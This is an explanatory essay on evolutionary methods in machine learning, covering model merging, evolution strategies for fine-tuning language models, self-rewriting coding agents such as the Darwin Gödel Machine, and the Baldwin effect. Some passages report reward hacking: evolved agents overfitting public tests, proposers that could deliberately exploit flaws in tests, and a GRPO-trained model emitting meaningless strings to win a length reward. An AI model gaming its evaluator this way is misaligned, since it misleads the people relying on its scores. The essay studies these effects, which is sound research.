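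CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is harder to classify. It draws variants from a cloud of Gaussian noise around a central point, moves the centre towards the high scorers, and stretches the cloud along the directions of recent successful steps. If good solutions lie along a narrow valley, the cloud grows long and thin, and most variants stay in the valley. Each round is still blind, because steps in either direction along the valley are equally likely, and if the task changed between rounds, the next variants would still come from a cloud shaped for the old task. But the run as a whole is not blind, because the shape of the cloud summarises earlier scores, and this bias is useful as long as the task stays the same. Grimmer's model gets a similar effect without adapting the mutations, which are blind Gaussian noise. For a given slope, the population moves further along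 directions in which its members already differ more.

Crossover, which builds a child from parts of two parents, is blind if the program chooses at random which parts to take from each. The parts themselves are not random, because both parents have survived earlier rounds of selection.

Whether a language model's edits are blind depends on the prompt. If the prompt contains only a program and a request to change something, the model will favour edits that leave the code working, because it learned from code that people mostly wrote to work. This bias is strong, but it would be the same for any task, so the edits are blind. If the prompt also describes the task, or includes the parent's score or error messages, the edits change with the task and count as directed. They may still fail most of the time, since directed variation only has to improve the odds of success.

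### Crossover and merging

Crossover works only if the parts it exchanges play the same role in both parents. In sexual organisms they usually do, because both parents inherited the same arrangement of genes from common ancestors. Separately trained networks share no such arrangement.

A network can compute the absolute value of its input *x* with two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations. Each unit returns what it receives if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 receives *x*, unit 2 receives −*x*, and the network outputs their sum, so an input of −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3. A second network, trained from another starting point, may have the same two units in the opposite order and behave identically. But a child network that takes unit 1 from the first and unit 2 from the second has the same unit twice, so it returns 6 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −3. Averaging the parents'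 parameters is even worse, because the incoming weights of 1 and −1 cancel and the child returns 0 for every input.

A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders, so two independent training runs will almost never produce the same one. Mixing two networks whose units are in different orders can produce a damaged network, which researchers who evolve neural networks call the competing conventions problem. Reordering one network's units to match the other's before mixing them reduces the damage but doesn't always remove it, since the two networks may also have learned different intermediate calculations.

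Networks with a common ancestor start out with their units in the same order. Suppose a developer makes two copies of the first network and trains one on positive inputs and the other on negative inputs, both towards a new target of 1.2 times the absolute value. Unit 1 of the first copy then has an incoming weight of 1.2, and unit 2 of the second copy has an incoming weight of −1.2. A child that takes the improved unit from each parent matches the target on all inputs. Averaging all the parents' parameters instead gives 1.1 times the absolute value, which is wrong everywhere but has half the mean squared error of either parent.

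Merging two models can fail even if their parameters are in the same order, because the values between those of the two parents must also make a good network. If both parents have changed little from their common ancestor, the output changes almost in proportion to the parameters, so half of each change has about half its effect. This approximation fails after long separate training, much as animal populations produce less viable hybrids the longer they have been apart. When the parents are still similar enough, merging lets developers produce variants with little computation. In some systems, the merged models also compete for training examples.

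### Noise in actions and noise in parameters

A robot in a corridor has ten steps to reach a reward ten steps to its left. Under action noise, an untrained policy picks left or right at random at every step, so the robot reaches the reward in one attempt out of 1,024 on average. Parameter noise changes a number inside the network before the attempt and keeps it fixed throughout. If that number sets the robot's preferred direction, half of the variants walk left at every step to reach the reward.

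A robot that succeeds because of action noise was lucky. A copy of its policy again has one chance in 1,024 of succeeding, so heritability is zero. Under parameter noise, every exact copy of a successful policy also succeeds, because the parameters caused the success. A genetic algorithm copies whole policies, so it needs variation in the parameters. Reinforcement learning can use action noise because it reinforces the recorded actions instead of copying the policy.

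OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as guessing and checking on actions, and evolution strategies as guessing and checking on parameters. Adding noise to actions often makes early policies jitter on the spot, while adding it to parameters allows policies that do one thing consistently. Scoring the whole attempt also works better when the benefit of an action comes much later. But each attempt changes every parameter at once and gets only one score, which doesn't show which step went wrong. In OpenAI's tests on simulated robots, evolution strategies needed up to about ten times as much experience as reinforcement learning. In a preliminary experiment on recognising handwritten digits, where the slope can be computed exactly, they were as much as 1,000 times slower than gradient descent.

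Parameter noise also misses some behaviour that action noise finds. In the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, random actions occasionally lead the player to a key, while a network with random parameters is very unlikely to get there. The corridor shows one way this can happen. Under random actions, a route that alternates left and right has the same 1 in 1,024 chance as any other, but no setting of a single preferred direction will produce it. Noise can also change the parameters without changing what the policy does. All the variants then get the same score, so none can be selected over the others.

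### Programs and agents written by language models

In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), the variants are programs and language models write the mutations. A user supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores other code. The system puts earlier programs into a prompt, a language model writes a modification, and the evaluator runs and scores the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, highly ranked programs go back into the database. The ranking also preserves variety, either by keeping separate islands of programs or by using MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind (of each length, for instance).

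These mutations are directed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes them as "not random character flips", because the model draws on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the human user.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the program that writes the edits. The system started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code. The language model's parameters stayed fixed while the code around it evolved. Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so each agent wrote its own offspring, and a better agent should in principle also produce better mutations. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites on a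 benchmark.

A new agent entered an archive if it ran and could still edit code, and it stayed there for good. The system drew parents from the archive with probability proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The rule excludes only agents with perfect scores. The first factor is 0.5 for an agent that solves half the tasks and about 0.047 for one that solves a fifth, so the better agent is ten times as likely to be a parent if neither has offspring. After ten working offspring, though, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below that of the childless weaker agent.

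Another model, OpenAI's o1, planned each mutation. It read the log of a task the parent had failed, together with the tests for that task, and proposed one general improvement, which the parent then wrote into its own code. Even with this guidance, only 51.3 per cent of the agents generated on the main benchmark could still edit code.

That benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair reported faults in real software projects. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. During the search, the Polyglot winner had scored 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks. The sample wasn't easier in general, because the starting agent did about as well on it as on the full set. The winner probably scored higher on the sample through luck or a fit to those 50 tasks, as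 one would expect after choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions, which they scored on the same samples:

| Version | Who becomes a parent, and who writes the offspring | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive; it writes its own offspring | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the highest scorer; it writes its own offspring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
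| Without self-improvement | Any agent in the archive; the starting agent writes all offspring | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Without the archive | Always the latest working agent; it writes its own offspring | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without the archive received the same kind of informed proposals but never chose between agents by score. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Always breeding from the highest scorer recovered more than half of the full system's gain. The rest seems to come from keeping weaker agents available, since the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a greedy search would not have bred from them. The smaller Polyglot gaps are less certain, because the difference between 38 and 30 per cent on 50 tasks is only four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of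 2.3, but that doesn't show how much the weaker versions vary.

Some of the evolved code may suit only one language model. On Polyglot, it raised the scores of two other models by only about one point each. But the evolved SWE-bench agent still scored 59.5 per cent when Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent.

An agent's own score may be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses alongside the original, guides its search by the performance of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Clade performance is closer to biological fitness than a benchmark score is.

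In AIDE², a 2026 system from Weco AI, the agent that proposes mutations does not change during the run. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had this agent propose 99 rewrites of a second agent, which improved code on tasks such as training a machine-learning model. Each rewrite started from the best version so far. The second agent saw only public scores, while the system chose among versions using hidden data. In eight days the system accepted seven rewrites, and the second agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

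Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. If all 100 versions had been equally good and the grades pure noise, the *k*th version would have set a new record with probability 1/*k*, which adds up to about four new records after the first version. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs is about what noise alone would give. Stronger evidence is that the final agent beat the starting one on four benchmarks not used in selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any that were.

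The final agent contains useless code as well as improvements. One rule lowers the rating of solutions whose scores look like flukes, but replays showed that it had never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which other components matter.

They also tested whether an evolved agent writes better mutations than the engineers' agent. Three runs with each as the author gave average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, which they called inconclusive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores were about ten points higher when evolved agents wrote the offspring. It is therefore unclear whether selecting agents for how well they do the task also reliably makes them better at writing mutations.

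### What is left for selection to explain

A system that proposes new variants and is already good at programming could make most of the progress without selection, and the Price equation would count that progress in its transmission term.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much it helps to choose parent programs by score, using two baselines that don't. The first is best-of-*n* sampling of programs from a language model. The second puts randomly chosen working programs into the next prompt and repeats this for a few generations. They compared both with *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), in which language models mutate and recombine earlier programs. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem,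 so the ranking is uncertain, but any benefit from choosing the best programs as parents can't have been large.

How people stated the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one of the problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated that problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

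Records of the searches also suggest that selection accumulated little over many generations. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each 100 rounds long. The median chain of parents from the final program back to the first was only six steps long on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. They also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each to a model ten times. The replays almost never reproduced the program, but they typically recovered about three quarters of its score. Much of each advance was therefore likely once the prompt existed, although the prompt already contained programs chosen by earlier selection.

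Good evidence supports the usual reply that proposals still have to be tested. In AIDE², 92 of 99 rewrites failed to beat their parent, even though a strong model had written them after reading the earlier results. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30 per cent of the lines that models added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. Both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines also depend on testing, since they score their programs and return the best. Their result is evidence against the need to select parents repeatedly, at least on those problems, but the final choice of program is as important as before.

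Suppose random typing would produce a good program once in a trillion attempts, and a language model produces one once in a hundred. The model's knowledge makes each attempt ten billion times more likely to succeed. A test provides the remaining factor of a hundred by identifying which program to keep.

The model's knowledge comes from earlier testing, because it learned from code that programmers had tried out and kept. That testing happened before the run, so it isn't evidence that selection within the run produced the knowledge. Whether selection produced it at all depends on how the model was trained and whether that kind of training counts as selection.

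Testing variants helps only to the extent that the score measures the right thing. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove that more variants per generation always speed up adaptation in a mathematical model of agents that generate and test their own variants. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, more variants lead the agents to that behaviour faster.

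Directed variation could make this worse, because a proposer that reads the tests can deliberately exploit their flaws, while blind mutation finds them only by chance. It doesn't have to, though. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked how much of the gain remained when that code ran inside a real training program. The starting agent produced gains that didn't carry over in 55 per cent of 38 cases, and the final agent did so in 32 per cent, though the search hadn't selected for this difference.

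## Evolution strategies and selection by weighted average

An evolution strategy changes a policy's parameters with undirected Gaussian noise, so its progress has to come from how the program uses the scores. The earliest version kept the better of two policies. The modern version uses a weighted average of the variants instead of keeping any one of them, so the parent can improve even when every variant scores worse than it does.

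### From the better of two to a weighted average

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) traces the original method to work that the engineer Ingo Rechenberg published in 1965. One parent has one mutated child, and the program keeps whichever scores higher. In the earlier toy network, with one parameter at 1 and a target of 3, a child at 1.4 would replace the parent and a child at 0.6 would not. As long as the scores are exact, the parent never gets worse. But the method makes no use of a rejected child, even though the lower score at 0.6 suggests that increasing the parameter would have helped.

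Later evolution strategies scored many children and combined the better ones into the next parent, as CMA-ES does. From 2008, Daan Wierstra and colleagues developed natural evolution strategies, which use every child, including the low-scoring ones. OpenAI's 2017 method is a simplified form of these, and the version researchers now apply to language models is even simpler.

In each round, the program draws *N* lists of random numbers, one list per child, with one number from a standard bell curve for every parameter. It multiplies a list ε by the noise size σ, adds the result to the parent's parameters θ, and scores the child. It then converts each child's score to a z-score *Z*, the number of standard deviations by which the child beat or missed the children's average. Finally, it moves the parent:

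θ(new) = θ + (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size, often set to half of σ.

The parent moves towards children with above-average scores and away from those with below-average scores. Suppose the toy network's parent is at 1 and its two children are at 0.6 and 1.4, with σ at 0.4 and random numbers of −1 and +1. The worse child has a z-score of −1 and the better one +1, so multiplying each z-score by its child's random number gives +1 in both cases. With α at 0.2, the parent moves to 1.2, a value that neither child had.

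Because z-scores are relative, adding 100 points to every score has no effect, whereas it would under proportional selection. The formula doesn't include the parent's score, so the program never checks whether any child is better than the parent.

### Thirty children for billions of parameters

Researchers generally assumed that language models were too large for the method. OpenAI's experiments used about 10,000 children per round on networks far smaller than these models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 children to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

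The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached about 55 per cent with the same number of problem evaluations. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more probable. On the smallest model, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning never got above 0.5 per cent.

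The method needs little memory, because the program computes no gradients and can regenerate each child's noise from a stored random seed. Each child always generates its most probable next piece of text, so two children can differ in score only because their parameters differ. The score can be anything a program can compute. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for judging in one run whether they could answer a question posed in a separate run. Ordinary gradient computation can't trace the link between the two runs.

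The small population has worked for other groups too, but they have not reproduced the large lead over reinforcement learning. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also used 30 children, on a newer model with 4 billion parameters. Their evolution strategy scored 75.1 per cent on Countdown after 100 rounds and 78.6 after 300, compared with 74.5 for GRPO. On chemistry questions, it was behind GRPO after 100 rounds and slightly ahead after 300.

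Population sizes other than 30 can also work, and larger models seem to need fewer children. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared populations of 8 to 64 on school mathematics problems. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with just two children per round after they stopped converting scores to z-scores. With two children, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless there is a tie, so the parent moves just as far when the better child solves one more problem than the other as when it solves a hundred more.

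It isn't obvious why so few children are enough, since thirty random directions among billions give a very poor estimate of the slope. Gan and Isola (2026) suggest in *Neural Thickets* that thirty are enough because many directions around a pretrained model's parameters lead to improvements. Thirty children would then probably include some good ones, and the method would work like any other evolutionary search, by finding better candidates and moving towards them. If so, some of the children should beat their parent.

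### When every child scores below its parent

Dailey and colleagues checked this by scoring the parent alongside its children. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, with 30 children per round for 500 rounds. The noise size was 0.001 and the step size 0.0005. In every round, they scored each model on the same 800 problems.

At the start, a fair share of the children scored higher than the parent. That share then fell to about zero and stayed there for most of training, while the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, on Sudoku, and with a 60,000-parameter image-recognition network that learned handwritten digits from a random start, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining. The effect was weaker when each round used fewer problems, as expected if noisy scores let some children score higher than the parent by luck.

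To measure the effect of noise, Dailey and colleagues saved the parent every 100 rounds and generated 300 children from it at each of nine noise sizes, from a tenth to twice the size used in training. Before training, the average child scored about as well as the parent at every noise size, and more noise only widened the spread of scores. After 100 rounds, more noise consistently meant lower scores. By round 500 on Sudoku, children with the noise size used in training scored several standard deviations below the parent, while some with much less noise still beat it.

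Runs with a tenth or a quarter of the usual noise made much less progress on Sudoku, although more of their children beat the parent. The likely reason is that scores are jagged at a fine scale. Along a random line through parameter space, the model's accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than the usual noise. If the children are all very close to the parent, these jumps hide the differences that matter.

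Children further away are worse, but their scores still show which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at all nine sizes and found that scores at large and small sizes were mostly positively correlated, though the correlation weakened as the sizes grew further apart. A direction that does less damage than the others at a long distance therefore tends to be one of the better ones at a short distance.

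They then tested whether the program could follow only the best child. In each round it took the best of the 30, shrank that child's noise to the length of a normal step, and added the result to the parent. The parent improved over 500 rounds, but clearly less than with the weighted average. Picking a single winner, as in a tournament of size 30, uses only part of the information in the scores.

### Why the parent still improves

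A small example shows the effect. Suppose a parent scores 50, and one direction in parameter space raises the score by 4 points per unit. Four children get different amounts of noise in that direction, and the noise in all other directions lowers each child's score by 10 points.

| Child | Noise in the useful direction | Score | z-score | Noise × z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 44 | +1.26 | 1.26 |
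| B | +0.5 | 42 | +0.63 | 0.32 |
| C | −0.5 | 38 | −0.63 | 0.32 |
| D | −1 | 36 | −1.26 | 1.26 |

The products average 0.79. With a noise size of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the parent moves 0.40 in the useful direction and gains 1.6 points.

The parent also moves in the other directions, but much less than the children did. Random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of four has a quarter of the squared length of one. The step size of 0.5 divides the squared length by four again. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the parent loses 10/16 of a point, or about 0.6. It then scores about 51, although its best child scored 44.

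In this example, all four children lose the same 10 points, so their z-scores don't change. A large network is close to this case, because different draws of noise have almost the same length. With 7 billion parameters, the lengths typically differ by less than one part in 100,000.

The damage grows with the square of the distance because of curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A partly trained model is near the best value in many directions, so moving either way lowers the score, and moving twice as far lowers it four times as much. In the mathematical model that Dailey and colleagues use, the average child loses (σ²/2) tr *Q*, where tr *Q* is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The parent's step loses about (α²/2*N*) tr *Q*. With their settings, that is 1/120 of the average child's loss. If the children average 12 points below the parent, the sideways part of the step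 lowers the score by 0.1 points.

The expected improvement per round is then approximately

αρ|*g*| − (α²/2*N*) tr *Q*

where |*g*| is the slope in the steepest direction and ρ is the correlation between the children's scores and their noise in that direction. Population size appears only in the second term, so extra children help by reducing the damage, and they stop helping when little damage is left. When the researchers measured single steps on Sudoku with different populations, the improvement levelled off at about 30 children.

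Only a tiny part of each step goes in the useful direction. In the best case, where ρ is 1, the parent moves a distance α in the steepest direction and α√((*d* − 1)/*N*) at right angles to it, where *d* is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 children, it moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the steepest direction, and the ratio is worse if the scores are noisy. With a single random direction the ratio would be about 84,000 to 1, so averaging 30 children improves it only 5.5 times. Progress is still possible because the sideways movement is spread over billions of directions, most of which barely affect the score. The typical parameter changes by only 0.00009 per round.

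The same model explains why following the best child worked less well. If the scores are exact, the best of 30 children has, on average, 2.04 standard deviations of noise in the steepest direction. After the program shrinks that child's noise to the length of a normal step, the step makes only 37 per cent as much progress as the weighted average and does a similar amount of sideways damage.

Dailey and colleagues also derive the noise size that gives the largest expected gain. The noise has to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the jaggedness of the scores, but small enough that curvature doesn't hide the slope. If 100 directions are equally curved and the others are flat, children at the best noise size score up to five standard deviations below their parent on average, so low-scoring children can be a sign that the settings are good.

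The parent's sideways steps add up over a run. Hoy and colleagues, who independently derived a similar split between signal and noise, treat these steps as a random walk whose expected squared distance from the start after *T* rounds is α²*Td*/*N*. With their settings, this gives distances of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, while the models trained with GRPO had moved only 1.0 and 1.8. In biological terms, most of the change in the parameters is drift, because the scores hardly differ from one direction to another. Hoy and colleagues point out that others have found similar random walks in the evolution of the influenza virus.

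Most of this drift has little effect on the trained task. Ba and colleagues reset the smallest parameter changes to zero, then progressively larger ones, and accuracy dropped noticeably only after most of the changes were gone. But drift may damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found little forgetting overall, so the damage probably depends on the tasks and the length of training.

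### Robustness to mutation

The modern formula follows the slope of the children's average score, so it can favour a policy that doesn't have the highest score itself. Suppose policy A scores 90 but its children (its mutated copies) average 60, while policy B scores 80 and its children average 75. Rechenberg's method would keep A over B, although B is better by the children's average.

Claus Wilke and colleagues showed a related effect in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs that copied themselves fastest won at low mutation rates, but at high rates they could lose to slower programs that mutations harmed less. For example, if a fast program makes ten copies and a fifth of them work, it leaves two working offspring. A slower program that makes six copies, half of which work, leaves three. Wilke and colleagues called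 this effect "survival of the flattest", because the slower programs that win occupy flatter regions of the fitness landscape, where a mutation changes fitness less.

Joel Lehman and colleagues reported something similar for evolution strategies in 2018. According to Qiu and colleagues, Lehman's team trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters in two ways, with an evolution strategy and with finite differences, a method that estimates the slope at the parent itself. The networks from the evolution strategy were more robust to random changes in their parameters. The mechanism differs from the one in digital organisms because Wilke's robust programs displaced fragile rivals, whereas an evolution strategy has a single parent, which moves to flatter regions because its children score higher on average there.

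It is less clear that training a language model with 30 children has this effect. In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, noise hurt the trained model much more than the original, which is the opposite of what selection for robustness would suggest. But the original model had less skill to lose. A fairer test would add the same noise to a model that reached the same score through gradient training.

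Qiu and colleagues believe that robustness also makes the method less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy did not, even without the penalty. They think this is because an exploit usually depends on precise parameter values, so the children around it score badly. But they tested this on one task, with four runs per setting, and their explanation would not apply to an exploit that still works after noise is added to the parameters.

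### How many problems a model can solve

Training can make a model better at problems it often solves while making it worse at problems it rarely solves. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, while model B solves each of them 40 per cent of the time. With one answer per problem, A scores 50 per cent and B scores 40 per cent. With two answers, A still scores 50 per cent, but B scores 64 per cent.

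*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy on mathematics tests, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning was often better when the model gave one answer, but the evolution strategy usually took the lead at about two answers and extended it as the number grew. With enough answers, some original models also did better than their versions trained by reinforcement learning, but none did better than the version trained by an evolution strategy.

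They also counted the problems that a model became able or unable to solve after training. On a set of olympiad problems, the model trained with the evolution strategy gained 56 and lost 15, while a publicly available model trained by reinforcement learning gained 33 and lost 49. The gains matter because a method could also avoid losses by hardly changing the model.

Several of these researchers helped develop the 2025 method, so the independent comparison by Ba and colleagues is useful. They gave both methods the same amount of computation and averaged the results over several tests:

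| Model | One answer: original | GRPO | Evolution strategy | 32 answers: original | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

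With 32 answers, the evolution strategy scores higher than GRPO and the original model in all four cases, but only by 0.9 to 3.4 points over GRPO and 0.1 to 1.8 over the original. With one answer, GRPO always scores higher, and the evolution strategy left Qwen2.5 7B slightly worse than the original. When Ba and colleagues tested the trained DeepSeek model on tasks outside mathematics, it scored 89.3 per cent with 32 answers, against 89.6 for the original. There is fairly consistent evidence that evolution strategies preserve coverage better than GRPO, but only weak evidence that they add much to it.

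Ba and colleagues suggest that variety among the children preserves coverage. If one policy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and another solves it 10 per cent of the time, and each answers once, at least one answer will be correct 91 per cent of the time. If a single policy that succeeds half the time answers twice, at least one answer will be correct only 75 per cent of the time. But users get only the parent. Ba and colleagues prove that the parent can inherit the advantage if its success rates stay close enough to those of a mixture of the children weighted by score. It is not clear how often real training meets that condition.

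### Selecting individuals or estimating a direction

The modern method can be read as selection. Suppose each child left 1 + *Z*/2 copies, so that an average child left one and a child two standard deviations above average left two. By the Price equation, selection would then change the children's average parameters by the covariance between copies and parameters, which equals the parent's step when α is half of σ. The selection intensity would be 0.5, slightly weaker than in a pairwise tournament. The correspondence fails only for children more than two standard deviations below average, which would have to leave a negative number of copies. If scores are normally distributed, each round would have fewer than one such child on average.

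On this reading, the results of Dailey and colleagues are not paradoxical, because selection depends on differences among the children, and the children can differ even if they are all worse than their parent. In the earlier maze example, selection raised the average even though every copy came out slightly below its parent. The evolution strategy has a further advantage, because the parent takes on the shift that selection would cause but very little of the damage that the noise did to each child.

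The other reading is that the children are only samples for estimating the slope. This reading is supported by how little the new parent resembles any of them. With 30 children and the usual settings, a step brings the parent about 3 per cent closer to its best child and takes it about 4 per cent further from its worst, so there is hardly more reason to call the best child its ancestor than the worst. The new parent is more than ten times closer to the old parent than to any child.

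The second reading describes the mechanism better. Fitting the Price equation is not by itself evidence of selection, and the copies in this version are imaginary. Lewontin's conditions require variants that reproduce. A child in Rechenberg's method reproduces when it replaces its parent and has mutated children of its own, but no child in the modern method does. Takeover time and premature convergence therefore don't apply to the modern method in their usual sense. The program discards the population every round and draws a new one around a single parent, so no variant can spread.

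## What is inherited

If a policy learns between one copying and the next, its offspring could inherit either the parameters it started with or the ones it ended with. Anyone who combines gradient descent with a population of policies has to choose between these, and also decide whether to score each policy before or after it learns.

Two toy networks show how much depends on these choices. As before, each has a single parameter with a target of 3, but now each also has its own step size. Network A starts at 1 with a step size of 0.1, and one gradient step moves it to 1.4. Network B starts at 0 with a step size of 0.3 and moves to 1.8. B is worse before learning and better afterwards. Suppose that only the better network leaves a copy:

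| Scheme | When the program scores | Winner | Where the copy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Before learning | A | 1 |
| Baldwinian | After learning | B | 0 |
| Lamarckian | After learning | B | 1.8 |

The Lamarckian scheme is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described the Baldwin effect in 1896. In the Baldwinian scheme, B wins because it learns well, but its copy starts again from 0, with B's large step size and none of what B learned with it. Inheritance in this scheme is also Darwinian, because learning affects which genotypes succeed but only the starting genotype passes on.

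Animals mostly follow the Baldwinian scheme, because what a bird learns changes its brain but not the genes in its eggs. For neural networks, the Lamarckian scheme is easier to program, because training overwrites the starting parameters and a programmer who wants to pass those on to offspring has to save a copy.

### How learning can guide evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a problem that evolution can hardly solve without learning. Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, each either present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is useful. A combination with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none, so without learning, selection cannot favor organisms that are closer to the useful combination.

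Each connection has a gene that is correct, incorrect or undecided. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, half the genes are undecided, a quarter are correct and a quarter are incorrect. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections and stops if it finds the working combination. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19*n*/1000

where *n* is the number of guesses it has left. An organism born with the whole combination is therefore 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never finds it. Offspring mix the genes of two parents. If a parent's gene was undecided, the child gets an undecided gene, whatever the parent guessed.

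Without undecided genes, an organism with the combination would appear by chance about once in 1,050 generations. It would then mate with an ordinary organism, and their offspring would almost certainly not inherit the combination.

With learning, an organism can succeed if it has no incorrect genes and not too many undecided ones. Ten undecided genes allow 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 guesses find the right one about 62 per cent of the time. In the starting population, about one organism in 1,800 succeeds, so the first success should come within a few generations. Selection can then favour organisms with more correct genes, because each further correct gene halves the number of combinations to try. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes learning as giving value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, incorrect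 genes soon disappeared and correct ones spread.

But nearly half the genes were still undecided after 50 generations. This is probably because the first successful organism typically has about 11 undecided genes, and its descendants take over so quickly that the correct versions of some of these genes can vanish, as in premature convergence. The simulation had no mutation to bring them back. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation showed only that selection easily favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect, as they define it, also requires the learned behaviour to become genetically fixed, and the remaining undecided genes show that this was at best half finished.

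Another objection, raised in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, is that Hinton and Nowlan used random search instead of learning proper. An organism that guesses 19 connections correctly gets no signal that it is close, whereas gradient descent would use such a signal. In this respect the simulation probably understates what learning can contribute. The flat fitness landscape has the opposite effect, because learning helps most when selection has no other fitness differences to act on.

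### Passing on the ability to learn

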